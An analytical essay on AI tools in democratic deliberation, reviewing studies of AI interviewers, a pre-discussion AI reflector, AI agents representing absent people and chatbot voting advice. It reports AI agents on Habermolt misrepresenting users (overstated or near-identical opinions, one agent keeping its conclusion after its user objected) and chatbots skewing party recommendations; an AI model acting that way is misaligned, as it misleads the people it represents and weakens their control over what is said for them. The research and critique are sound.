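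Their evidence on generalising is harder to interpret. They showed participants cards from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the scenario they had chosen. People picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values carry over between scenarios. But the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which would have narrowed any gap. A card that applies equally well to a question about riot weapons and to a girl considering an abortion may also be too general to help much with either.

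To test robustness, the researchers checked whether people whose first answers sounded ideological felt less well represented at the end, and found no correlation. This is a fair response to the suspicion that the chatbot tries to convert such people. It doesn't show what would happen if a campaign group told its supporters what to say, and the researchers claim robustness only for well-meaning participants who repeat slogans.

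### What 500 Americans reported

The evidence for legitimacy comes from the trial's participants, 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the group produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. There was little open conflict. In its first report on the trial in October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute said it had enough votes to consider 71 possible arrows and had dropped only two because people disagreed about their direction.

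In the survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair. The fairness question covered only the position of each participant's own value, not the whole graph. Participants saw their value with two of its neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. An appendix to the paper describes what is apparently the same 89% as people who endorse the winning value ahead of their own, but someone can think their value's position is fair and still prefer that value to the winning one.

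The researchers also ran two comparison groups of 300 people each, who submitted and voted on comments as in Collective Constitutional AI. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant. But its participants had a personal conversation with an attentive chatbot, which may be more enjoyable than voting on strangers' comments, regardless of how the answers are used. No one had yet used a model trained on the graph, either. The Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

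Three other answers matter more for the question of understanding: 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking, about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. These are good figures for 15 minutes' work on divisive subjects, but they are all participants' own reports of understanding, and the trial did not test what they had learned, even about themselves. The researchers could have asked people before and after the interview, with no card in view, what they would attend to in a new case, and compared their answers with those of people who had spent the same 15 minutes writing alone.

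Without such a test, it is hard to know why people recognised themselves in their cards. Some had probably found words for something they had long cared about, but others may have accepted a well-written suggestion. Edelman and colleagues make this objection to rival methods, warning that after a long conversation with an AI system it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they accepted. They believe a structured definition of values gives some protection, but "Religious Adherence" suggests it doesn't give enough.

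### Later studies of AI interviewing

Edelman and Klingefjord have since made the method part of a larger programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that institutions as well as AI systems should work from "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how their values fit together. It uses Moral Graph Elicitation as an example and describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* says that a large "synthetic" moral graph for training an openly available model is in progress. If "synthetic" means that a model supplies the values, the graph might improve chatbots, but nobody would learn about their own values by helping to make it.

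In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert human. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text from each student. However, only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, calls the results promising but by no means evidence that the software can replace expert interviewers.

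People seem comfortable with AI interviewers but don't seem to prefer them to human ones. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 60 of 66 participants rated the experience positively, and that some felt less judged than they might have with a person. When participants were asked to compare the two, 25 leaned towards a human interviewer, 13 towards the AI and 28 towards neither.

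Even a long interview may miss what decides people's choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. A second model tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person, while always guessing the majority's answer would have scored 40.7%. Follow-up questions tailored to the person helped no more than fixed ones. Another model examined the errors and, for 85% of them, found nothing in the transcript that could have distinguished the right answer. The transcripts did help to identify people's personality types, so the interviews had picked up something about them.

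Su and colleagues' study did not test Moral Graph Elicitation. Their interviewer covered ten broad areas of a person's psychology, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot asks what someone attends to in one kind of choice, which is closer to what the transcripts lacked. So the result could support Klingefjord and colleagues' case for asking better questions. It could also mean that people's accounts of their values are a poor guide to what they choose, or that many people have no settled priorities for an interviewer to find. Other ways of profiling people have problems too. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred values from ordinary chats, and 75% of participants thought a standard questionnaire had described them better.

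Researchers could test people's values cards by giving them to a model and asking it to predict those people's choices in new dilemmas. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes a similar test for values about privacy. Participants would make decisions in a role-playing game, a language model would help write a moral profile of each, and researchers would measure how well the profile predicts that person's decisions in new scenarios. A good score would show that the profile is accurate, but researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the participant understands her own values better.

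## AI as a questioner that prompts reflection before discussion

An AI reflector questions people for their own benefit before they discuss a matter and decide it themselves, whereas an interviewer asks questions for whoever will use the answers. For example, a chatbot might ask the bus driver what she knows about the cameras, what she is only assuming and what a supporter would say. Even if nobody kept the transcript, she might arrive at the council meeting better prepared.

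### A compass for public debate

Revel and Pénigaud set out the political theory behind the reflector in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), which *Philosophy & Technology* published in 2026 under a new title. They propose that a language model first talk privately with each person about an open question, prompting them to reconsider their view and offering arguments, testimonies or contrary facts where these would help. A model then summarizes everyone's considered opinions, showing where the group agrees and where its differences look irreconcilable.

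They judge such tools by two criteria. The mirror criterion is that a method should help the public recognise itself. The reflective criterion is that people should have thought about what they want in light of other, conflicting values. An ordinary poll can meet the first but not the second, because it collects whatever opinion a person has at the time.

Revel and Pénigaud don't want the summary to bind anyone, mainly because they doubt there is a single collective will to measure. Defensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as they did with the five residents' rankings of the ban, the warrant and the trial. Under a rule that awards points for each place in a ranking, an option can lose even if most voters rank it first. The form of the ballot matters too, since secrecy protects voters from pressure but also spares them from having to answer for their choice.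 Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare a summary of public opinion to a compass, which helps people find a direction without prescribing the route.

Revel and Pénigaud's other reasons concern authority. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer interviews one selected voter and then decides who will govern. They argue that even a very accurate version of that machine would be worse than an election, because people can consent to a voting rule when everybody can see that each ballot counts once, whereas nobody can verify that a language model treated every contribution equally. A model can also produce a plausible justification for almost anything, but citizens can't hold it responsible as they can a mayor. And if people believed the system to be wiser than themselves, they would have no standing to contest its ruling.

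AI reflectors belong in what Habermas calls the informal public sphere, where people argue and discover what they think. Parliaments and courts still make the decisions and justify them. A town council could come under pressure from a summary, but it would still have to answer for its vote.

This is a good argument against binding use, but some of it also applies to using the summary as a guide. The Habermas Machine selects its statements through a simulated election that researchers can inspect. Revel and Pénigaud hope to drop the predicted ballots and have the model work directly from people's words, but they concede that the result would be harder to interpret. They also warn that leaders could use summaries to rationalise decisions they had already made. They write that the reflector has no gatekeepers "other than seemingly subservient" language models, but whoever writes the prompt is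 also a gatekeeper, because that person decides what the model asks.

They acknowledge that members of a citizens' assembly, who meet over several weekends, form a group with a common purpose and take responsibility for its proposals. No summary of private conversations can do that. But typically only about 8 to 13% of the people invited to an assembly accept. The private conversation could be open to everyone, and it requires less trust than the summary, because a resident can ignore a question she finds useless.

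### Thinking alone and thinking in company

The idea that much of democratic deliberation could happen inside one person's head predates language models. In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), Robert Goodin wanted to extend deliberation to societies too large for everyone to talk to everyone else. He suggested that people imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about, and ask what those others would say about a proposal. The retired teacher could do this for the driver without meeting her, if she had heard enough about people like the driver.

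Some evidence suggests that private thought accounts for much of the change in people's attitudes even when they meet to deliberate. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. But this was only one jury, and the information phase gave jurors new facts as well as time to think, so it is hard to attribute the change to reflection alone.

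*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Goodin's proposal with the argumentative theory of reasoning. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber put the theory forward in 2011, and Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore applied it to deliberation. They argue that human reasoning evolved largely to produce and evaluate justifications in arguments with other people. It works tolerably well in a group, where others attack weak reasons, but a person reasoning alone tends to collect support for what she already believes. If they are right, the teacher sent home to reflect will come back with the same opinion and better arguments for it.

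Goodin anticipated this kind of problem and devoted a section of his argument to the dangers of internal deliberation. Whether the problem arises depends on how well a person can think of objections to her own views. A chatbot might help by raising objections she misses, and she would not face the embarrassment of losing an argument in public.

### Reasons and explanations

What a person is asked to think about may matter as much as whether she thinks about it alone. Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it step by step. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

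Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the idea to politics in 2013. Their participants rated how well they understood a policy, tried to explain step by step how it would produce its effects, and then rated themselves again. Explaining lowered their ratings, and their positions became less extreme. Listing reasons for a position did not have this effect. The difference makes sense because a person can give a reason such as "it will catch criminals" without knowing how the police choose the faces on the watchlist or who checks a match, but trying to explain how the policy works exposes those missing steps.

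However, the moderating effect is doubtful. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, explaining a policy still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, but it did not make their positions less extreme.

### Seven minutes before a discussion

Li and colleagues tested the reflector at Google DeepMind. Revel, a proponent of the idea, is one of the paper's two senior authors, although the paper publishes its prompts and survey questions. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed data from the 1,173 who completed the experiment in 391 groups of three.

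Each participant read a short, neutral briefing on one policy. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), an end to federal funding for public broadcasters, and the use of live facial recognition by local police. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- **Reflector:** They chatted with a version of Gemma, Google's openly available language model.
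- **Written prompts:** They wrote alone about their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew, didn't know and were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason.
- **Video:** They watched an unrelated YouTube video, so that everyone waited equally long.

They then discussed the policy for ten minutes in a text chat with two other people who had prepared in the same way. No AI took part in the discussion.

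The reflector's instructions covered the same topics as the written prompts. It was told not to persuade, praise or criticise the user, not to try to make anyone less extreme, and to keep its replies to two or three sentences. It could ask how the policy would work in practice or introduce one opposing consideration. If a user asked for a fact, it suggested that she look it up. This design is more restrained than the one Revel and Pénigaud had in mind, since their reflector might supply facts and would then write a summary for the group.

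In one Medicaid conversation, the reflector's questions helped a participant see a problem with their own argument. The participant, who mildly favoured work requirements, said that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. When the reflector asked how this would work in practice, the participant admitted to having only an abstract argument. The participant then remarked that health is the greatest source of wealth, and the reflector asked how that fitted with the principle. The participant replied that the policy seemed "somewhat circular", because people can't work without health. In the discussion afterwards, the participant told the group that the rule might unfairly hurt people too ill to work.

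### Whether the discussions were better

To measure the quality of the discussions, Li and colleagues adapted the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for coding political debate that Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. It scores each relevant message on seven dimensions and adds up the results.

| Dimension | What earns the highest score |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Responding to something another person said |
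| Level of justification | Giving at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | Appealing to the common good or to the needs of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | Saying something positive about the people affected |
| Respect for demands | Saying something positive about others' proposals |
| Respect for counterarguments | Acknowledging an opposing argument and valuing it |
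| Constructive politics | Seeking common ground on the policy under discussion |

"I'm against it" would score very low. A group's score is the average of its messages.

Groups that had used the reflector scored 0.23 points higher than those that had watched the video. That is hard to interpret without knowing how much groups usually differ, so the researchers also report Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores:

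$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. The value of *d* was 0.31 for the reflector compared with the video. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reflector group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This is a real gain for seven minutes' preparation, but someone reading a few transcripts might not notice it.

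The reflector's advantage over the written prompts was *d* = 0.27. The written prompts made discussion neither detectably better nor detectably worse than the video did (*d* = 0.05). An appendix to the paper claims that solitary reflection makes discussion worse, but the results don't support this. The reflector's advantage over the video held under several alternative calculations. Its advantage over the written prompts was less robust, and narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers weighted each group member equally instead of each message.

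The benefit appeared in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposite sides, where *d* rose to 0.38 against the video and 0.30 against the written prompts. The reflector made almost no difference in the other 88 groups. This pattern is consistent with the reflector mainly preparing people for disagreement, and it is encouraging for a town divided over its cameras. But 88 groups are too few to rule out a similar benefit. Their topics also differed, with about three-quarters of them discussing public broadcasting, which may explain part of the contrast.

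It is less clear what improved. Justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to find common ground were all slightly higher than with the video, but none of these differences was significant on its own. Reflector groups gave significantly better justifications than groups that had used the written prompts, but this was one of 21 such comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for making so many.

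The index has an advantage over the surveys in the mediation and interviewing trials because it records what people did rather than what they thought of themselves. But good manners can raise a participant's score even without understanding. Li and colleagues illustrate the reflector's effect with two participants who both strongly opposed live facial recognition on privacy grounds. The one who had used the reflector told the group that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people, but that once an agency has it "they can use it for anything". This participant averaged 7.4 on the index, while the other, who had written alone, averaged 3.8, with short remarks about being misidentified and about police officers stalking their wives.

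Yet the second participant, who scored low, had already acknowledged in their notes that the cameras probably help to find missing people and solve crimes. No one had suggested this to them, whereas the reflector had put the public-safety argument directly to the first participant. The second participant had therefore stated the opponents' reasons at least as well as the first, but didn't repeat them to the group. The discussion was poorer for this omission, even though the participant understood the reasons.

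### What participants thought they understood

After the seven minutes and before the discussion, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the reasons of people with the opposite view. Reflector users rated themselves about a quarter of a point higher than those who watched the video (*d* = 0.16) or answered the written prompts alone (*d* = 0.17). They also reported more empathy with opponents than the written-prompts group, by a similar margin.

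After the discussion, most of these differences were no longer significant, but the gap in empathy between reflector users and writers remained so. Li and colleagues suggest that the reflector had given people an early experience of deliberation, and that the others caught up once they had deliberated too. That may be right, but the estimated lead in understanding opponents barely shrank, from about 0.24 points to 0.21, while its margin of error grew. These figures are about as consistent with a small lasting benefit as with none.

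People who answered the written prompts rated their understanding of the policy itself 0.3 points lower than people who had watched an unrelated video (*d* = −0.20), and the discussion that followed did not bring their ratings back up.

The written prompts probably lowered the average rating of understanding because they led more people to notice gaps in their knowledge. Everyone who received these prompts was asked to write down what they did not know, and 41.7% explicitly admitted a gap. The reflector raised the matter only when this seemed useful, and 21.5% of its users admitted a gap. In both conditions, people who admitted a gap rated their understanding at about 4.2 out of 7, while those who admitted none rated it at about 5, close to the video watchers' 4.9.

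The drop in ratings may well have made them more accurate. Participants had read only a brief introduction to the policy. If a woman lowers her rating from 5 to 4 after finding that she can't say which databases the police would search, she probably has a truer picture of her own knowledge than before. Li and colleagues describe the drop as a successful replication of Fernbach's finding, which goes too far because the written prompts never asked anyone to explain step by step how the policy would work. The study also didn't test participants' knowledge, so some of them may have come to underrate what they knew.

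The same reasoning raises a problem for the reflector, because its users felt they understood the policy as well as the video watchers did. If people were overconfident to begin with, most of them stayed that way. The reflector improved discussion, but it was not the treatment that made people more aware of their ignorance. A designer could try to achieve both aims by having the reflector always ask what the user doesn't know. But users who admitted a gap tended to give slightly weaker justifications in the discussion, so the two aims may conflict.

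### Whether reflection hardened opinions

People who wrote alone became slightly more extreme, as Mercier and his co-authors would predict. After the seven minutes, they were 0.13 points more extreme than the video watchers on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest for or against). The difference was barely statistically significant and had disappeared by the end of the discussion. Reflector users fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group, so the experiment doesn't show that the reflector prevents entrenchment.

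Group composition had a larger effect than preparation. During the ten-minute discussion, members of groups without opposing views became 0.32 points more extreme, however they had prepared, while the views of members in divided groups hardly changed. The researchers did not randomly assign people to like-minded groups, but the contrast fits the argumentative theory fairly well, because people seem to need an opponent and like-minded groups don't provide one.

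The reflector also affected when people changed their minds. Before the discussion, 30.1% of its users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end, the average change was similar in size and direction across all three conditions. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the reflector did not steer people on these policies. However, a question about the policy alone would not detect a change in value priorities, which even a neutral conversation with AI might cause.

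The reflector prompted 53 people to look something up, and the 22 who said they had done so changed their opinions more than participants did at any other stage. This result is similar to the one from Goodin and Niemeyer's jury. With so few people it is only a hint, but it suggests that some of the benefit of reflection may come from getting people to look for information.

### The scorer, the prompt and the practice

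Gemma, the model that served as the reflector, also scored the transcripts. Its scoring was blind to how each group had prepared, but people who have just talked with a model for seven minutes may pick up its phrasing, and a model may give higher scores to prose like its own. To check the scores, Li and colleagues had Gemini, another Google model, rescore every message, and its scores for the groups correlated at 0.88 with Gemma's. Human raters also scored 108 messages, and for the 89 that both they and Gemma judged relevant, the total scores correlated at 0.70. Agreement was much worse on some dimensions, such as respect for counterarguments, where the human and Gemma scores matched exactly for only 43% of those 89 messages.

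These checks show that Gemma's scores are not arbitrary, but they are less useful for detecting a small, consistent bias. If Gemma had given every reflector group an extra quarter of a point for familiar phrasing, which is about the size of the whole effect, its scores could still correlate highly with the other raters' scores. The researchers already have Gemini's scores and could report whether the reflector groups also score higher on those. Human scores for a few dozen complete discussions from each condition would be an even better check.

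The questions also may not have caused the difference. Reflector users had spent seven minutes typing to one partner before they typed to two more, so they may have been more warmed up than people who had written alone or watched a video. The reflector also helped them sum up their view near the end, which gave them something ready to say. An experiment could separate these effects by adding one group that chats with a neutral model about an unrelated subject and another that receives a summary of their opinions without being questioned.

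The result doesn't carry over to commercial chatbots, as Li and colleagues say. Companies build those to answer questions, so a resident who asks one whether to support the cameras will probably get facts and arguments. The reflector's instructions ruled out most of that. But the reflector's model and prompt are public, so a town could offer its residents much the same tool.

In the experiment, all members of a group prepared in the same way. At a real council meeting, perhaps only a handful of residents would have spent seven minutes with the reflector beforehand. Those residents might improve the whole discussion, a possibility Li and colleagues hope to test next, or they might find that nobody else wants to discuss counterarguments.

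## AI as a representative or voting adviser

All the systems described so far need people to take part in each decision. Even seven minutes per question adds up, because the council that votes on cameras this month will vote on bus fares and a housing estate next month. Some researchers therefore want AI to represent people. They argue that nobody needs to take part in every decision if an AI speaks for them faithfully and they can correct it when it doesn't.

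### The argument from limited attention

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) recall an old explanation of why voters know little about politics. Learning about the issues takes far longer than voting, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so staying ignorant is rational for someone who considers only what she herself gains and loses. Parties reduce the work by bundling policies, but no bundle suits everybody. A bus driver might like one party's policy on fares but dislike its policy on policing.

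A personal software agent could consider each policy separately for a voter. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a test of this idea from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models trained on some of these choices predicted other choices more accurately than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers would always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing ones Bolsonaro's. That rule is a crude baseline, but it is roughly what a voter accepts when she votes for a whole programme.

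In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) add that agents could speak for people in discussions that are closed to them because the subject takes training to follow or depends on information that governments and companies can't readily share.

### What counts as faithful

Suppose the driver sends an agent to discuss the cameras. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, think that writing exactly what she would have written is the wrong test of whether the agent represents her faithfully. In their view, the test is too strong because her exact wording doesn't matter if other words would have the same effect, and too weak because small differences can grow during a discussion, as each contribution affects the next draft.

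They propose judging the agent by the result. A representative is faithful if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person taking part herself. Slightly simplified, their measure of how far agents fall short is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^*,\tau\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde{\pi},\tau\big]\Big)$$

Here ω is the group's decision, τ is the procedure for reaching it, π\* is how the members would really behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when agents replace some or all of them. *Q* gives the value of the decision to each member, and 𝓛 measures the gap between the two expected values. The measure takes the largest gap across all the procedures and values in the test, so a perfect representative scores zero.

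An agent can pass this test while giving the wrong reasons. If the driver's agent opposes the cameras on privacy grounds and the council only counts those for and against, the result is the same as if she had come. The agent would fail under a procedure that asked what should happen once the software passes a bias test. So how demanding the definition is depends on which procedures the test includes. In a large group, one person rarely changes the outcome, so even a bad agent could pass.

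Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on 1,662 sessions from the research on the Habermas Machine. They trained language models on critiques by 1,828 participants, then had the models write critiques on behalf of 462 others, using each person's opinion and the group's draft statement. In a session about a wealth tax, one participant warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The larger trained model gave almost the same warning. The smaller one left out the objection and simply agreed with the draft, praising its nuance.

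When trained agents wrote the critiques for a whole group, predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained agents did significantly worse. But when the researchers replaced only one person's critique, a language model's comparison of the final statements showed little difference between good and bad agents, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques.

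Models produced all these scores, and the participants never said whether the agents represented them. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling an agent faithful. They say they train agents to simulate decisions and don't advocate replacing accountable humans with them.

### Habermolt

*Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name where Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues let AI agents deliberate for absent users. A new user chats with her agent, which saves what it learns about her in a text document called its memory. The agent looks through the open deliberations at intervals she sets and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site then picks a winner using the Schulze method, as the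 Habermas Machine does.

The user can also send her agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews her about the topic. She can edit its memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the one action by her agent that a language model judged most likely to misrepresent her.

At the time of writing, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To look for signs that the agents were expressing the language model's views instead of their users', the researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They turned the opinions into lists of numbers, as in the study of the Habermas Machine. The cosine similarity of two such lists, *a* and *b*, is

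$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which suggests unrelated meanings. The researchers averaged it over pairs of opinions from the same deliberation.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on the site | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through software that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
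| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial memories of their users. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Thirty-three opinions is a small sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to interviews. People who complete an interview may hold stronger or more unusual views, and they may choose more divisive topics. Similar opinions can also be accurate. If every resident wants independent tests of the software, faithful agents will all say so. A better check would be to compare the agents' opinions with ones that users wrote before seeing them. Still, 36 identical openings are hard to explain by agreement among users, and a town that relied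 on such agents might see a consensus that its residents don't share.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. On a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), two language models rated how easily a policymaker could act on them at 2.2 and 1.5. The same models rated Habermolt's method as representing the agents better than nine alternatives. But they based these ratings on each agent's opinion and its stored profile of the user, so any mistakes in those would have carried over.

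### How often users corrected their agents

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site, only 8 had ever revised one, and 82% of opinions never changed. The edit counts don't show how many users read an opinion and were happy with it, and how many never looked.

A few users told their agents what was wrong, and their complaints are more informative than the totals. Some thought an agent had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. The site probably encouraged this overstatement by instructing agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words like "however". Other users wanted to add a second consideration that the agent had left out, and one complained, "I don't even know what this is saying."

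These users could recognise a misrepresentation when they saw it, which is easier than writing an opinion from scratch, but getting it fixed was harder. One user objected to an argument that cited the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Users abandoned 3 of the 12 exchanges of this kind without saving a new version. About half the complaints followed an email asking people to review risky-looking opinions, so users probably correct opinions even less often when they aren't prompted.

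Correcting an agent's memory changes only what the agent writes afterward. If the driver discovers in June that her agent has misstated her view since January, she must find and fix each earlier opinion herself. Low and colleagues point out that this work grows with the number of deliberations the agent has joined, so the users who save the most time also have the most opinions to check.

One remedy is to ask the person for approval first. According to *Supercooperation* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a workshop in Seoul, the Japanese party Team Mirai collects policy ideas from citizens through a chatbot and receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches her experience. This safeguard is sensible, but checking the summary takes some of the attention that a representative is supposed to save.

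### Agents in a budget discussion

Anthis and colleagues tested agents in discussions where people wanted different things. They first had language models play imaginary people and gave each person an agent. Five agents then discussed how to divide a budget among four AI policy priorities, such as restricting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

The researchers measured an agent's influence by comparing its persona's preferred budget with the final one. If the persona's preferred split is 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settles on 25% each, the gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

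Across 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write at length, be less cooperative or state their persona's preferences in numbers. Speaking later also increased their influence. In a second experiment, which used only Google's models, final budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 to a persona's preference when that persona had an agent in the group and 68.8 when it did not, a difference of about six points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 raised similarity by about 3.4 points, more than half the effect of having an agent at all. In a town that used such agents, residents who knew how to instruct them would have an advantage unrelated to the reasons for their preferences.

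The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three procedures in random order. In one, the participant discussed a budget directly with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and took part in the discussion for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy by itself.

People were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves, rating direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI system. The abstract reports that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion. That figure matches one of the three satisfaction measures, while the effect sizes for the other two imply about 58% and 40%. Representatives closed 82% of the gap in fairness ratings, and their ratings did not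 differ significantly from those for direct discussion.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but some complained about a loss of agency, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants rated the agents' discussion as it happened, whereas someone using an agent to save time would not be watching and would have less chance to notice either problem. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people contribute, not to replace them.

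### Asking a chatbot how to vote

A voting adviser takes over less than a representative does, because the voter still casts the ballot. In several European countries, websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat compare people's answers to policy questions with the parties' positions. Chatbots now compete with these websites. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5% of UK voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the May 2026 local elections, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their 2025 parliamentary election.

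Atkinson and Saproza tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Flash does this job. They took survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes, immigration and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini received these answers and nothing else about the respondents' politics, and recommended a party to each. The researchers then calculated how closely each party matched each voter:

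$$\text{Congruence}_j = -\sum_{i} w_i\,\lvert x_i - z_{ij} \rvert$$

Here *x* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z* is party *j*'s position according to political scientists, and *w* is the importance of the issue to the voter. A perfect match scores zero. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, with importance 5, and at 4 on taxes, with importance 2. A party at 7 on both issues scores −(5 × 2 + 2 × 3) = −16. A party at 9 on both issues scores −(5 × 0 + 2 × 5) = −10, so it is the better match, even though it is further from her on taxes.

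If they had followed Gemini's advice, just over half the respondents would have voted for a party that matched them better than the one they chose. Just over 12% would have voted for a worse match, and most of the rest had already voted for the party Gemini recommended. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, which is encouraging because voting-advice websites mainly attract people who are already interested.

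Part of the gain comes from the study's design. The researchers scored the advice on the same three issues they had given Gemini, but respondents had also considered other things when they voted, including issues and candidates that the study left out. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and call their result a proof of concept. By their measure, the formula always finds the best party, and anyone can check its calculations. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of respondents. When the researchers asked Gemini a second time, it gave 85% of respondents the same answer as before.

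Because the errors did not cancel out, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with about 20% under the formula. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2% of respondents, compared with 5% under the formula.

Tests of chatbots in other elections found worse errors. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports in *AP warns* (2025) that four chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases. The University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that some parties hardly appeared even when their positions matched the voter's perfectly. In a Hungarian test described in Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*, ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90%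 of trials that used a detailed profile based on Tisza's positions.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He set out his principles and raised immigration himself as an issue on which he leans left. He probably got more practice in applying his values than someone who only asks which party to vote for. But Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, warns in the same report that a chatbot may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leanings, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Voters would then feel they understand more without doing any better on a test of their understanding.

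### Knowing what the agent should have said

A person can correct a representative only if she knows what it should have said. The driver would notice at once if her agent supported unrestricted use of the cameras. She might not notice if it opposed them on privacy grounds, because she agrees with the conclusion and privacy is a respectable reason. To catch the mistake before a bias test made it matter, she would already need to understand her own objection well enough to apply it to different circumstances.

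Voting advice has the same weakness, because the people who know least about the parties could gain the most from good advice but are also the least able to recognise bad advice. For example, a German voter whose views on immigration are close to the CDU's can reject a recommendation to vote for the AfD only if she knows roughly where the two parties stand.

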